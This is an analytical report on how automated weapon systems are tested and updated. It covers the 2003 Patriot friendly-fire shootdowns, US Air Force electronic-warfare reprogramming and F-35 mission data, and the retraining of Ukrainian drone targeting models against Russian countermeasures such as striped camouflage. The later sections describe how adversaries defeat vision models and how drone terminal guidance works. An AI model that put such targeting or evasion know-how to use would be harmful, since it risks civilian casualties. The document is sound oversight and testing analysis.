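During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, whose three crew members died. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriot therefore shot down only about one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, but friendly flights so outnumbered enemy missiles that two of its eleven engagements were mistakes. By the earlier formula for failure-free trials, testers would have needed about 61,000 trials without an error to rule out a rate of one in 20,500.

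The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly, received no answer and fired in self-defence.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an inquiry that found many contributing causes. Patriot's classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that an aircraft descending normally met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's encrypted transponder, which answers identification queries, had also failed, probably without any warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded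 the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, so it could not use that as a fallback. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew also saw little of the wider air picture.

Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The inquiry estimated about a minute and concluded that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. In that time the crew could have done little except accept or reject the computer's classification, whereas a minute might have allowed them to check it.

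Commanders wanted that second look, so after the Tornado was lost they told units to put their launchers on standby. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which meant that an order to ready a launcher was also an order to fire. The change needed no new software and was in use within eleven days.

On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. By Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The director either did not know or did not remember that they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead. Unlike the correction sent to Dhahran, which arrived too late, the 2003 correction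 came quickly, but it still failed because the officer giving the order did not have its effect in mind.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further shootdowns of friendly aircraft but largely disabled the missile defence, since there is often no time to ask permission to stop a ballistic missile. Luckily, Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. A later feature called Weapon Safe was a better solution. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), another article by Hawley, explains that the feature requires operators to explicitly approve each engagement, without the drawbacks of putting launchers on standby.

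### Known faults and unprepared crews

Both identification failures were foreseeable. The encrypted transponder system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had built support for a robust fix. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. According to Hawley, software upgrades did not fully correct this, and the information never reached training or operating procedures. Developers assumed that crews would compensate for the errors, but nobody had tested whether they could.

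Crews had little preparation for that role. After 1991 the Army had cut operators' training and put less experienced people in the crews. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training for drilling routines at the expense of judgement, and described a culture of "trusting the system without question". Major General Michael Vane, who later asked Hawley to study the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

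Hawley is not a neutral witness, since these accidents vindicated his own warning, but the Defense Science Board reached a similar view. It found that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the crowded skies of 2003, and it recommended giving operators more control. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who tried to approve everything themselves. The same crew may therefore need to trust the system in one situation and doubt it in another, which they can do only if somebody has taught them where the system goes wrong.

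Hawley called the shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense and found that Patriot units fell short of a high-reliability organisation. He also reports that the Army then developed a new software version, Post-Deployment Build 6, largely to correct the problems of 2003. Before its main test in 2006, Army Research Laboratory staff saw crews complete their training events without reaching the required performance. During the test, attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more skill than the Army's training provided. The crews' poor preparation also weakened the test, because nobody could tell how much of a bad result was due to the software and how much to the crews.

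The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. But courses became only slightly longer, and it still routinely reassigned people before they became experts. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

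### Who answered for the shootdowns

US Central Command blamed the Tornado's loss on its failed transponder. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry accepted that the crew had followed the rules of engagement but counted those rules among the causes.

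The investigation of the F/A-18 shootdown was more critical of the soldiers. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries had wrongly identified the aircraft and that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, although the public summary did not explain how. An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, told Ricks (2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*) that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

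Hawley traced the causes to decisions that developers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Punishing an officer on duty would not have corrected those decisions, and the Army had no reliable way to make anyone else correct them. When a test revealed an equipment fault, the program manager had to produce a plan to fix it before release, and an independent evaluator tracked progress. When the 2006 test revealed a training fault, the same evaluator judged that it had no authority to require a plan from the commands responsible. It could tell them that crews were not ready, but they did not have to reply.

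## How the US Air Force reprograms electronic warfare systems

Patriot's engineers wrote and shipped their clock correction as an emergency. Updates of this kind are routine in electronic warfare, the contest to use radio and radar signals and deny them to an enemy. The US Air Force has a permanent unit that produces these updates.

A radar sends out pulses and detects their echoes. A radar warning receiver on an aircraft picks up the pulses, measures features such as their frequency, length and spacing, and compares them with a library of known signals. If it finds a match, it shows the pilot what kind of radar is transmitting and from which direction. A jammer can then transmit noise that masks the echo, or false echoes that mislead the radar. The right jamming technique depends on which radar has been identified, because a signal that works against one radar may have no effect on another.

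A mission data file holds the library and its countermeasures, in a format specific to each type of aircraft. On the F-35 stealth fighter, several of these files form a mission data load. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, this load also directs the sensors' search and helps them identify both friendly and hostile radars. A bad entry can therefore cause the F-35 to miss an enemy or mistake a friendly aircraft for one.

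An adversary can make a library entry out of date by changing the signal. This once meant physically modifying equipment, but a modern radar can change its behaviour as soon as its operators load new code. Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023) adds that adversaries will probably hide some modes in peacetime and switch them on in war. The libraries may therefore be least accurate when fighting begins.

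### From an unknown signal to a loaded file

The process begins when an aircraft records a signal that does not match anything in its library. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* describes how units send sensor data to reprogramming centres in the United States after the aircraft land. Colonel Joshua Koslov, who then commanded the unit responsible, said in 2023 that the data would amount to terabytes and that no link could move it from the front fast enough.

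Engineers, many of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, work out what has changed and whether it matters. For example, a radar that moves to another frequency within its listed range still matches its entry and may need no update. If the change matters, the engineers alter the entry or add a new one, choose a countermeasure, and produce the file in the format used by each aircraft that needs it.

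In the laboratory, signal generators feed imitation radar signals into the aircraft's electronics to test whether the new file picks out the threat while other radars are transmitting. Test flights can follow. The laboratory then sends the file to units around the world, which have to load it.

In 2023, Koslov described a Red Flag, one of the Air Force's large wargames, at which the loading step failed. A unit of older fighters "lost" several aircraft to a simulated threat that was missing from its files. Intelligence staff sent the data to Eglin, which returned an updated file in time for the next mission, unlike the Patriot correction, which reached Dhahran a day late. But nobody in the unit knew about the update, so the pilots flew without it and lost aircraft again. They loaded it before the following mission and had no such losses. A few missions are too few to measure how much the new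 file helped, but they show that delivering an update does not ensure that it is used.

A check of the version on each aircraft before take-off would have caught the mistake. Koslov said that Combat Shield, the Air Force team that assesses electronic warfare equipment, could not assess even the general readiness of the F-35's suite, because nobody had written that need into the aircraft's requirements.

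### Progress towards a three-hour update

The Air Force created the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in 2021, partly to shorten this process. The wing reprograms more than 70 systems of very different ages. Koslov said that the F-15 fighter and B-52 bomber had received updates every quarter, while his successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, said updates had historically come once or twice a year. In 2023 Koslov set a goal of three hours per update, which he called a "moonshot". He pointed to Ukraine, where both sides keep changing their drones to escape jamming, as a sign of how fast a future war might move. He planned to reserve the three-hour updates for the most dangerous new threats.

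Nine months later Koslov reported on Rapid Raven, the wing's first internal exercise of the faster process. According to Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven*, he said that more than half of the wing's systems, which the publication calculated as at least 35, now met the deadline. By then he described the deadline as a requirement in an Air Force instruction.

The wing ran the exercise itself, and Koslov's public account covered only speed, not how many of the rushed files were correct or how many aircraft loaded them. The starting point of the three hours also seems to have moved. In 2023 Breaking Defense counted from when a pilot detects the threat, which includes the time spent sending the data home. In its report on the exercise, it counted from when the wing receives intelligence about the threat. Under the second definition, a file could meet the deadline even if the data took a day to reach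 Eglin. An enemy that attacks communications would lengthen this transfer, which the second definition does not count.

Koslov would not say which systems were slow. Breaking Defense thought older aircraft probably lagged, because their electronics use unusual software and data formats that need custom work. That is plausible, but age cannot be the whole explanation. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* report for 2017 describes an urgent reprogramming exercise the year before, in which the F-35's laboratory needed twice the hours allowed by the Air Force standard, which laboratories serving older aircraft routinely met. The F-35 was the newest fighter in the fleet, but its engineers lacked hardware and their analysis tools were not designed for operational use.

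F-35 reprogramming has improved since then. A US Navy press release in October 2024 credited the squadron that reprograms the aircraft with helping to halve the production time for Marine Corps files, although it gave no starting figure. Trimble's *Rapid Electronic Warfare Update System Set For F-35 Test* reports plans to test a system intended to update the aircraft's threat library within hours instead of days or weeks.

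In September 2025 Fenner said in Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) that the wing had halved the time for reprogramming waveforms in some cases. A waveform is the pattern of a transmitted signal, and these waveforms are for attacking enemy systems. Engineers start from a commander's priorities, study the enemy equipment and test how badly a candidate waveform disrupts it. Only waveforms that reach a set level of disruption go on to more testing, in simulation or on a range. Faster waveform reprogramming does not show that more threat libraries meet the three-hour deadline. Fenner gave no new figure for that, and neither does DOT&E's 2026 report on the F-35.

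### Who accepts the risk of a shorter test

A three-hour update leaves little time for testing. In *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming*, Aronson describes the wing's proposed response, Agile Integrated Reprogramming, which is a faster wartime version of the usual process. Squadrons use its core tool, the Mission Data Risk Matrix, to balance speed against a full technical review and to tell commanders and aircrews what risk remains. Another component sends the files over secure military and commercial links. The 36th Electronic Warfare Squadron tried parts of the process at several exercises in 2022 and 2023, but Aronson, a public affairs officer for the wing, gives no results.

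According to this description, the squadron is responsible for estimating the risk, and the commander is responsible for sending aircraft out with a file that has been tested less than usual. Aronson does not say who has to sign, which risks need a more senior signature, or whether the squadron can refuse to release a file. He writes that squadrons communicate "an acceptable level of risk", but does not make clear whether the engineers or the commander decide what is acceptable.

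Who should accept the risk of a rushed file should probably depend on who would suffer from a mistake. If the file fails to recognise an enemy radar, the danger falls mainly on the air commander's own crews. The commander can weigh that danger against flying with the old file, which may not contain the threat. If the file labels a friendly radar as hostile, the danger falls on other units, which had no part in the decision. A single risk rating could hide this difference. It would be safer for the air commander to accept the first risk and for an officer responsible for all the friendly forces in the area to accept the second.

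### Who pays for testing F-35 mission data

The United States Reprogramming Laboratory at Eglin creates, tests and verifies the F-35's mission data, with a separate load for each major region. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown called for something similar for Patriot. Regional loads reduce the number of signals that the aircraft can confuse, but they add work. The laboratory must also support several versions of the F-35's electronics, so with five regions and four versions, a change to one widely used radar could require 20 new loads.

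In its 2017 report, DOT&E expected the first fully verified load for a new software version to take 12 to 15 months. Loads for the other regions would follow about three months apart. Meanwhile, new aircraft were arriving with an early load that the laboratory had only partly tested. DOT&E called the risk of using that load in combat "undetermined", so commanders had no sound basis for accepting the risk.

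The laboratory also had too few signal generators to imitate a modern air defence network. A file that identifies each radar correctly on its own may still misidentify them when many transmit at once. The Pentagon identified the need for better equipment in 2012 and budgeted $45 million for it, but the F-35 program office did not start the contracts. A study that the office sponsored in 2014 recommended 16 to 20 generator channels for each of the laboratory's two test lines. In 2019 each line went from three channels to eight.

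Test flights could have compensated for some of this, but DOT&E reported in its 2020 review that the program office had recently reduced or eliminated funding for flight tests of new loads. That left only laboratory tests, which DOT&E considered inadequate. DOT&E oversaw the testing but the program office controlled the money, and independent oversight is much less effective when the organisation being overseen can cancel the tests. The laboratory also writes the files it tests, so losing the flights removed an outside check on its mistakes.

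These findings are old, and the laboratory may have better equipment by now. DOT&E's 2026 report has no section on mission data. More recently, DOT&E has been concerned about security. Its *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* report for 2024 notes that testers had begun two cyber assessments of the laboratory, one of them a simulated attack. An intruder who altered a file there could affect every aircraft that loaded it. DOT&E also warned that frequent software releases were straining cyber test teams, and that some capabilities would enter service without a full cyber test.

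The F-35's own software, which the laboratory does not write, shows the risk of setting a release rate before building the capacity to test. From 2018 the program office planned a new version every six months. DOT&E (2024) found that laboratories and test aircraft could not keep up, and that the attempt delayed new capabilities compared with the original schedule. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* report for 2021 says that developmental testers lacked the money for comprehensive regression tests, and that fixes often damaged other functions. The program then moved to a one-year cycle, but DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* report, published in March 2026, says that the first version on that cycle had needed at least 13 iterations instead of the planned three, and was still not in the field more than 45 months after its first test flight. Engineers were also struggling to move the software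 to new computers, so the six-month target was not the only cause of the problems.

### How a library entry differs from a retrained model

Each entry in a simple threat library gives a permitted range for every measured feature, and a signal matches if all its measurements fall inside those ranges. Suppose an entry covers frequencies from 9.0 to 9.2 gigahertz and pulses 400 to 500 microseconds apart. If engineers extend the upper frequency to 9.4 gigahertz, the change can affect only the identification of signals between 9.2 and 9.4 gigahertz with that pulse spacing. Engineers can find out in advance which other radars transmit such signals and test the library against them.

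They can also check exhaustively for conflicts between entries. Two entries can match the same signal only if their ranges overlap on every feature. Adding an entry to a library of 1,000 therefore requires 1,000 comparisons, which a computer can make almost instantly. But somebody has to build the tool, and in 2016 the F-35's laboratory had no quick way to find ambiguities in its mission data.

Retraining offers no equivalent check, because nobody can read the new parameters and list the inputs that will now produce a different answer.

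Even a library update can have wider effects, because mission data also guide the search for signals. For example, a simple receiver that listens to 20 frequency bands in turn, for 50 milliseconds each, would return to every band once a second. If an update added five bands, it would return only every 1.25 seconds, and might then miss a brief transmission from a radar whose library entry had not changed. Real receivers are more sophisticated, but they too have limited time and processing power.

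Changes to program code can have even wider effects. Defense News' *Full weapons tester report highlights F-35 availability, software problems* (2022) reports that functions for the F-35's AIM-120 missile stopped working when developers tried to add another weapon. According to DOT&E, testers filed 17 deficiency reports in fiscal year 2025 on the capabilities of the newest software version for older F-35 computers. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing.

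Several lessons from reprogramming apply no matter how local a change is. A drone unit can miss an update just as the Red Flag pilots did, so somebody needs to confirm which version each drone is running. Whoever orders faster updates also has to expand testing to match. The program office should not be able to save money by cancelling independent testing, and crews need to know what testers skipped.

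Shortened testing is much harder to transfer to retrained models. When engineers change one library entry, they can concentrate on that entry, its neighbours and any effect on the search. A test of the same length on a retrained model would leave most of the possible changes unexamined. An armed force that applied the three-hour target to retrained models would therefore lack the main justification for such fast testing in electronic warfare, which is that engineers know what a change could affect.

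### Where AI is entering the process

AI is appearing first in the analysis of recordings. In late 2024 Fenner most urgently wanted software to pick out new or anomalous signals from the data reaching the reprogramming centres. He had seen promising products but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he was "not sold yet". Although he was responsible for making updates faster, his wing can only recommend tools and depends on other offices to acquire them.

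Fenner also wanted software that would spot anomalies during a mission, so that engineers could start work before the aircraft landed. A small model on board can already do some preliminary sorting, so there is less data to send. But if it wrongly classes a new threat as familiar and discards the recording, the engineers at Eglin will never see the signal. They could inspect every line of the resulting mission data file without noticing that an entry was missing.

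Retraining the sorting model could introduce this fault even if the earlier version had caught the signal. One safeguard is to keep a random sample of the recordings the model would discard and have people examine them. If they checked 299 independently chosen recordings and found no missed threat, the formula for failure-free trials would give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 of the discarded recordings contained one. That rate may still allow too many missed threats if the model discards millions of recordings.

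A more ambitious idea is "cognitive electronic warfare", in which a system on the aircraft would analyse an unknown signal and create its own countermeasure in flight. Koslov said in mid-2024 that such systems were still a few years away, and that in the meantime the data should go to the specialists at Eglin. Training one needed far more computing power than a pod under a wing could hold, according to Breaking Defense, and one aircraft might not record a new signal often enough to learn from it. Better computers and models may reduce the computing problem, but the shortage of recordings would remain unless aircraft shared them.

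Cognitive systems would also bypass the laboratory test and the central release of a common file. Two aircraft in one formation could learn different identifications for the same radar, much as units over Iraq developed different local practices. Designers could reduce this danger by limiting the AI to proposing ordinary library entries. A simple program on the aircraft could then compare each entry's ranges with those of known friendly radars and reject any overlap, however the model arrived at the entry. It could also record the entries it accepted so that engineers could examine them after landing.

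## Retraining drone guidance in Ukraine under Russian countermeasures

Ukrainian firms retrain vision models for drones. Many of these models run on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot steers into a target while watching video from the drone's camera. Nobody can read the models' parameters the way engineers at Eglin can read each library entry they change. The Eglin engineers can also test their changes in a laboratory far from any fighting, whereas soldiers at the front are often among the first to learn whether a new version of a drone model works.

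### From jamming to striped trucks

In 2022 Ukrainian soldiers relied largely on commercial drones, and by 2023 jamming had become a serious obstacle. A jammer transmits noise on the drone's frequency to block the pilot's commands, and the simplest response is to change frequency. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an interview study published by the Australian Army's research centre, reports that FPV drones used mainly two bands in 2023, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from 300 or 400 megahertz up to 1,200, and jammers along the front could not cover the whole range. Pilots also moved from analogue video to digital links that hop between frequencies, which, like changing frequency, did not require a trained model.

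The next response was to let the drone finish its attack without a radio link. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) dates Russia's first use of machine vision to mid or late 2023, on the Lancet-3 attack drone. Ukrainian forces demonstrated similar drones in March 2024. According to Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian guidance firm Twist Robotics, large-scale use began that month, but most units had lost interest by June. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports his explanation that another company had sold cheap kits without training anyone to use them.

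Both armies then turned to a cruder solution, drones that unreel a thin fibre-optic cable behind them and receive commands through it, so jamming has no effect. Russia was using these drones with considerable success from mid-2024, and in June 2025 Ukraine was still rushing to match Russian production. The cable also lets the pilot watch the attack and call it off until the last moment, and the drone needs no retraining when the enemy changes its paint.

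Russian developers continued to work on machine vision. They first tested the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen, in June 2024 and announced serial production in May 2025. That month a Ukrainian specialist observed six Russian drones flying as a group, which reportedly selected their own targets and needed no operator to authorise the strike. The Institute for the Study of War thought that Moscow's growing control over volunteer developers might slow such work, although the government had put about 243 billion roubles into 407 aircraft companies in 2023 and 2024.

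Russian crews were disguising equipment from computer vision by 2023, when they laid tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. An American official said the following year that this made it hard for many vision models to recognise a plane. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), which carries a France 24 report, dates the first pictures of striped trucks to late May 2026. That spring Ukraine had been attacking supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front with drones such as the American-made Hornet. Soon after the first pictures appeared, RFE/RL described a truck painted in black and white swirls, so the Russians may already have been varying the pattern.

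Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the images the model learned from. A Russian military channel quoted by Charter 97 doubted that the stripes would have any effect on current drones. Both gave opinions without reporting a trial. They could both be right, because the effect of the stripes depends on how much of the search the drone does itself.

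### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance software flies the drone through the last part of its attack. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm whose guidance module costs $50 to $100. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck and the onboard computer takes over. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame, another steers the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline as the view changes.

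This kind of tracking works without identifying the truck as a truck. The software follows whatever the pilot put in the square, but it can lose the target. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Lancet-3 lock onto an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

Automatic target recognition is a separate function that finds objects in the picture and labels them as tanks, trucks or people. ZIR, a module from another Ukrainian firm, does this from a kilometre away. Painted stripes can defeat recognition if the training images contained none, but they should do little against a pilot who has already picked out the truck by eye. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says its longer-range drones tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*.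 Paint mainly changes the texture, so a drone that really combined all three should be harder to fool.

Terminal guidance can work despite jamming because many Russian jammers protect only the 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle. The drone locks on from outside that area and crosses it without a link to the pilot. The pilot cannot abort the strike during the crossing, so the system loses a critical safety feature in the conditions it was designed for. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 11 seconds to cover 300 metres. In that time, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 180 metres and could pull in beside a bus.

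### Why the models are small

A guidance module has to run on a cheap chip, often on a drone that will fly only one attack. Ukrainian firms therefore train small models for narrow tasks, often starting from open-source vision software. Small models also need less data, which helps when a new type of target appears and few pictures of it exist. They can be more accurate too. The ministry's own AI team, Avengers, found that several small models, each trained for a particular type of drone footage, analysed video much more accurately than one large model.

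Using separate models for different cameras gives testers an advantage over using a single large model. If a firm retrains only the model for one thermal camera, the other models don't change and their test results remain current. However, any of the retrained model's answers may still change.

Having many combinations of model and drone also makes testing harder. ZIR's software can run on anything from a quadcopter to a fixed-wing aircraft, but each new drone needs manual adjustments, and integration takes several weeks to a month. A firm with six models and ten types of drone would have 60 combinations to check, because even a different camera angle might take a model outside the conditions in which it was tested.

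### How long an adaptation takes

Molloy writes that the war has forced innovation cycles to take weeks instead of months or years. The study draws on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone developers, and Australian officials and specialists. They are well placed to judge the pace, but the claim is a general impression rather than a measurement of how long each response took.

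CSIS gives a more specific figure for Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train its model, and then updates all the stations remotely. The week covers only data collection, and drones are harder to update than fixed, networked stations. The case is still useful because it shows the whole process, from the appearance of a new threat to the updating of the model on every sensor.

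New ways of guiding a drone appear to have taken much longer, about a year or more. Jamming was widespread in 2023, yet in May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had spent almost two years testing machine vision still called it "raw". Tyuvik took eleven months to get from first tests to serial production. Ukraine was still behind on fibre-optic drones about a year after Russia had begun to use them effectively. "Weeks" probably describes adjustments to a product that already works, such as a new frequency or a retrained model.

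Even with the faster retraining cycle, the Russians have an advantage when they paint stripes on their vehicles. Humphreys estimated that a model would need retraining on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern. If the firm needed 3,000 images, and drones filmed 20 striped trucks a day with 10 usable frames from each, collecting the images would take 15 days, whereas a soldier can repaint a truck in an afternoon.

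Developers can shorten retraining by adding painted stripes to pictures they already have. Twist Robotics, for instance, generates training images in its own simulator and then refines its models on real drones. A firm could create hundreds of patterns at once to train the model to rely less on paint. The firm would still need real footage for the test, because a simulator that draws the stripes badly would put the same mistake into both the training and the test images.

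Besides speed, another difficulty is telling army trucks from civilian ones, since the Hornets search for targets on roads that both use. Green paint and the letter Z, which Russian forces use as a symbol of the invasion, are obvious cues that help a recognition model do this. If a model learns to ignore paint, it has to depend more on shape, and many military and civilian trucks have much the same shape. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, gave RFE/RL the example of a model trained on military buses, which nobody would want to generalise to school buses.

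Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road, of which 200 are military. The original model finds 140 of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 8 civilian ones. Stripes on the trucks reduce the number found to 80, so the developer retrains the model to accept more varied trucks. It now finds 140 again but wrongly flags 40 civilian vehicles. The update has restored the number of military vehicles found, which is the measure soldiers see most easily, but it has also multiplied false alarms by five.

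### From combat video to labelled frames

The Avengers team began as a group of volunteers in 2022, when Russian columns were moving along Ukrainian highways. It trained its first models on footage from roadside cameras. After the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, those models lost much of their value, and the team had to start again with drone video, in which objects appear at many sizes and angles. This was an extreme case of drift, since almost the whole operating envelope had changed within months.

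The team now belongs to the ministry's Delta project, a system that combines reports and drone video on a shared digital map. Drones stream their footage into Delta, and annotators label what selected frames show. The ministry had too few annotators, so volunteers and private companies helped. To keep the labels consistent, the team wrote rules that cover, among other things, resolution and season. The team can then filter the dataset to suit different users. For example, a manufacturer might ask for frames taken from the height at which its drone flies, with a similar camera, and train a model on them inside the ministry's protected system.

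The team also built a separate validation set that shares no content with the main one. If a model has learned to detect a certain tank, the validation set includes that tank in other colours, hidden in bushes or under an anti-drone net. The set is close to independent test data as long as the developers never see it. But the ministry's team also trains models, and it would be testing those itself.

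In March 2026 the Cabinet of Ministers opened the data to companies and foreign partners (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine grants partners access to battlefield data for AI training*, 12 March 2026). The ministry's statement, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, refers to millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights and promises training "without direct access to sensitive databases". In August the ministry gave Ukrainian firms access to the platform, Avengers Labs, which by then held 5 million frames. Britain became the first foreign partner on 24 August (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Up to 12 British defence firms may train models on the platform, according to Mukhina (2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*).

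Keeping the data inside the platform makes it harder for Russia to steal them or learn what the models can recognise. But a firm that cannot freely inspect the images has to trust the ministry's annotators, and may not notice that some images are mislabelled or show scenes the Russians staged. A mistake in the common dataset could also reach every firm that trains on it, leaving drones from different companies with the same blind spot.

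The ministry says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that a system trained on these data detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. The announcement does not give a false-positive rate, so the system could be flagging few or many objects that are not targets. It also does not explain how the ministry counted "all" targets. If people counted them by watching the same video, the total would omit vehicles that both they and the model missed. CSIS does give a false-positive rate for Zvook, of 1.6 per cent.

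### Who approves a drone and who tests it

Ukraine has no single developer or buyer of drone guidance. By mid-2025 more than 100 companies were working on it, and units sometimes paid for upgrades themselves. Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, funds developers and codifies weapons, while the Test in Ukraine programme tries them in combat, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*. Codification classifies a product in line with NATO standards, which makes it easier for the armed forces to buy in quantity. Brave1 also has a data platform, the Dataroom, built on software from the American company Palantir. The Dataroom concentrates on recognising enemy drones in flight, and the ministry reported in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that firms use it to validate models as well as train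 them.

State approval has been quick. In the first nine months of 2024 the authorities approved 140 types of drone system and 33 ground robots, or more than four a week. CSIS reports that they were also approving guidance modules as separate components. This lets a unit fit an approved module to many drones, but the firm that makes it can later retrain its model without changing the chip or the camera. Whether the retrained version needs a new approval is at least as important as how the module was first approved.

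The ministry does not address that question in its announcements about Avengers Labs and the Dataroom. Companies using Avengers Labs must have no ties to Russia and must not be under sanctions, and the ministry refers readers to Cabinet Resolution No. 310 for the other conditions. The listed conditions cover who may use the data and set no standard for the resulting models. The ministry also does not name anyone who must check a retrained model for attacks on the wrong target before a unit uses it. Such checks may still exist, since a government at war has good reason to keep test results secret and the announcements are about access to data, not approval of weapons.

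Firms have described their own practices in more detail. Twist Robotics trains each component in simulation, then adjusts it on real drones of each model. ZIR's developers collect complaints from new pilots and work with drone schools. The American company Skydio designed its older drone to meet American military requirements from the early 2010s. After jamming defeated that drone, Skydio made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024. In all three cases the developer learns directly from the people who use its product, with no office in between.

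### Success and failure at the front

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the hit rate of drone attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so units can often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a 12 per cent hit rate means about eight drones per hit on average and a 75 per cent rate means 1.3. The best pilots gain less because they already hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time.

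These figures come largely from interviews with the military and manufacturers, some of whom sell the modules. Soldiers and other developers were less enthusiastic at about the same time. The manufacturer who called the technology raw told a Ukrainian outlet that pilots struggled to bring quadcopters close enough to lock on, and that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away, whereas CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat. The success rate might also leave out drones lost on the way. If only half the drones launched got close enough to lock on, and 75 per cent of those hit, the overall rate would be about 38 per cent.

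Some failures had obvious causes. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that trees confused the targeting software and that it could mistake shiny puddles for vehicles. In one attack near Kharkiv, his team switched it on only after the first hit, and he found it most useful when the target was already burning. Bohdan, a pilot in another brigade, said it performed badly against vehicles on rough ground. Lyuba Shipovich, whose organisation Dignitas trains drone crews, said that units generally avoided AI targeting at the front, partly because of the risk to their own side. AI targeting worked best against fixed targets, such as radars, 40 to 120 kilometres away.

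Most of this evidence is more than a year old, and the models and data have improved since. AI guidance was also rare at first. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones Ukraine began buying in 2024 equalled about 0.5 per cent of the number it built that year. By June 2026, however, the ministry wanted computer vision on every drone at the front.

Some of the better evidence of recent success comes from the Russian side. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv's Hornet Drones Attack Key Russian Supply Road Deep Behind Lines* reported that in May 2026 Volodymyr Saldo, who heads the occupation government in part of Kherson region, banned civilian vehicles from some stretches of highway and prohibited civilian car travel at night. Saldo had no motive to exaggerate what Ukrainian drones could do. The striped trucks also suggest that some Russian units take machine recognition seriously. Neither the bans nor the stripes show how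 much of the Hornets' success is due to AI, since human operators can find trucks too.

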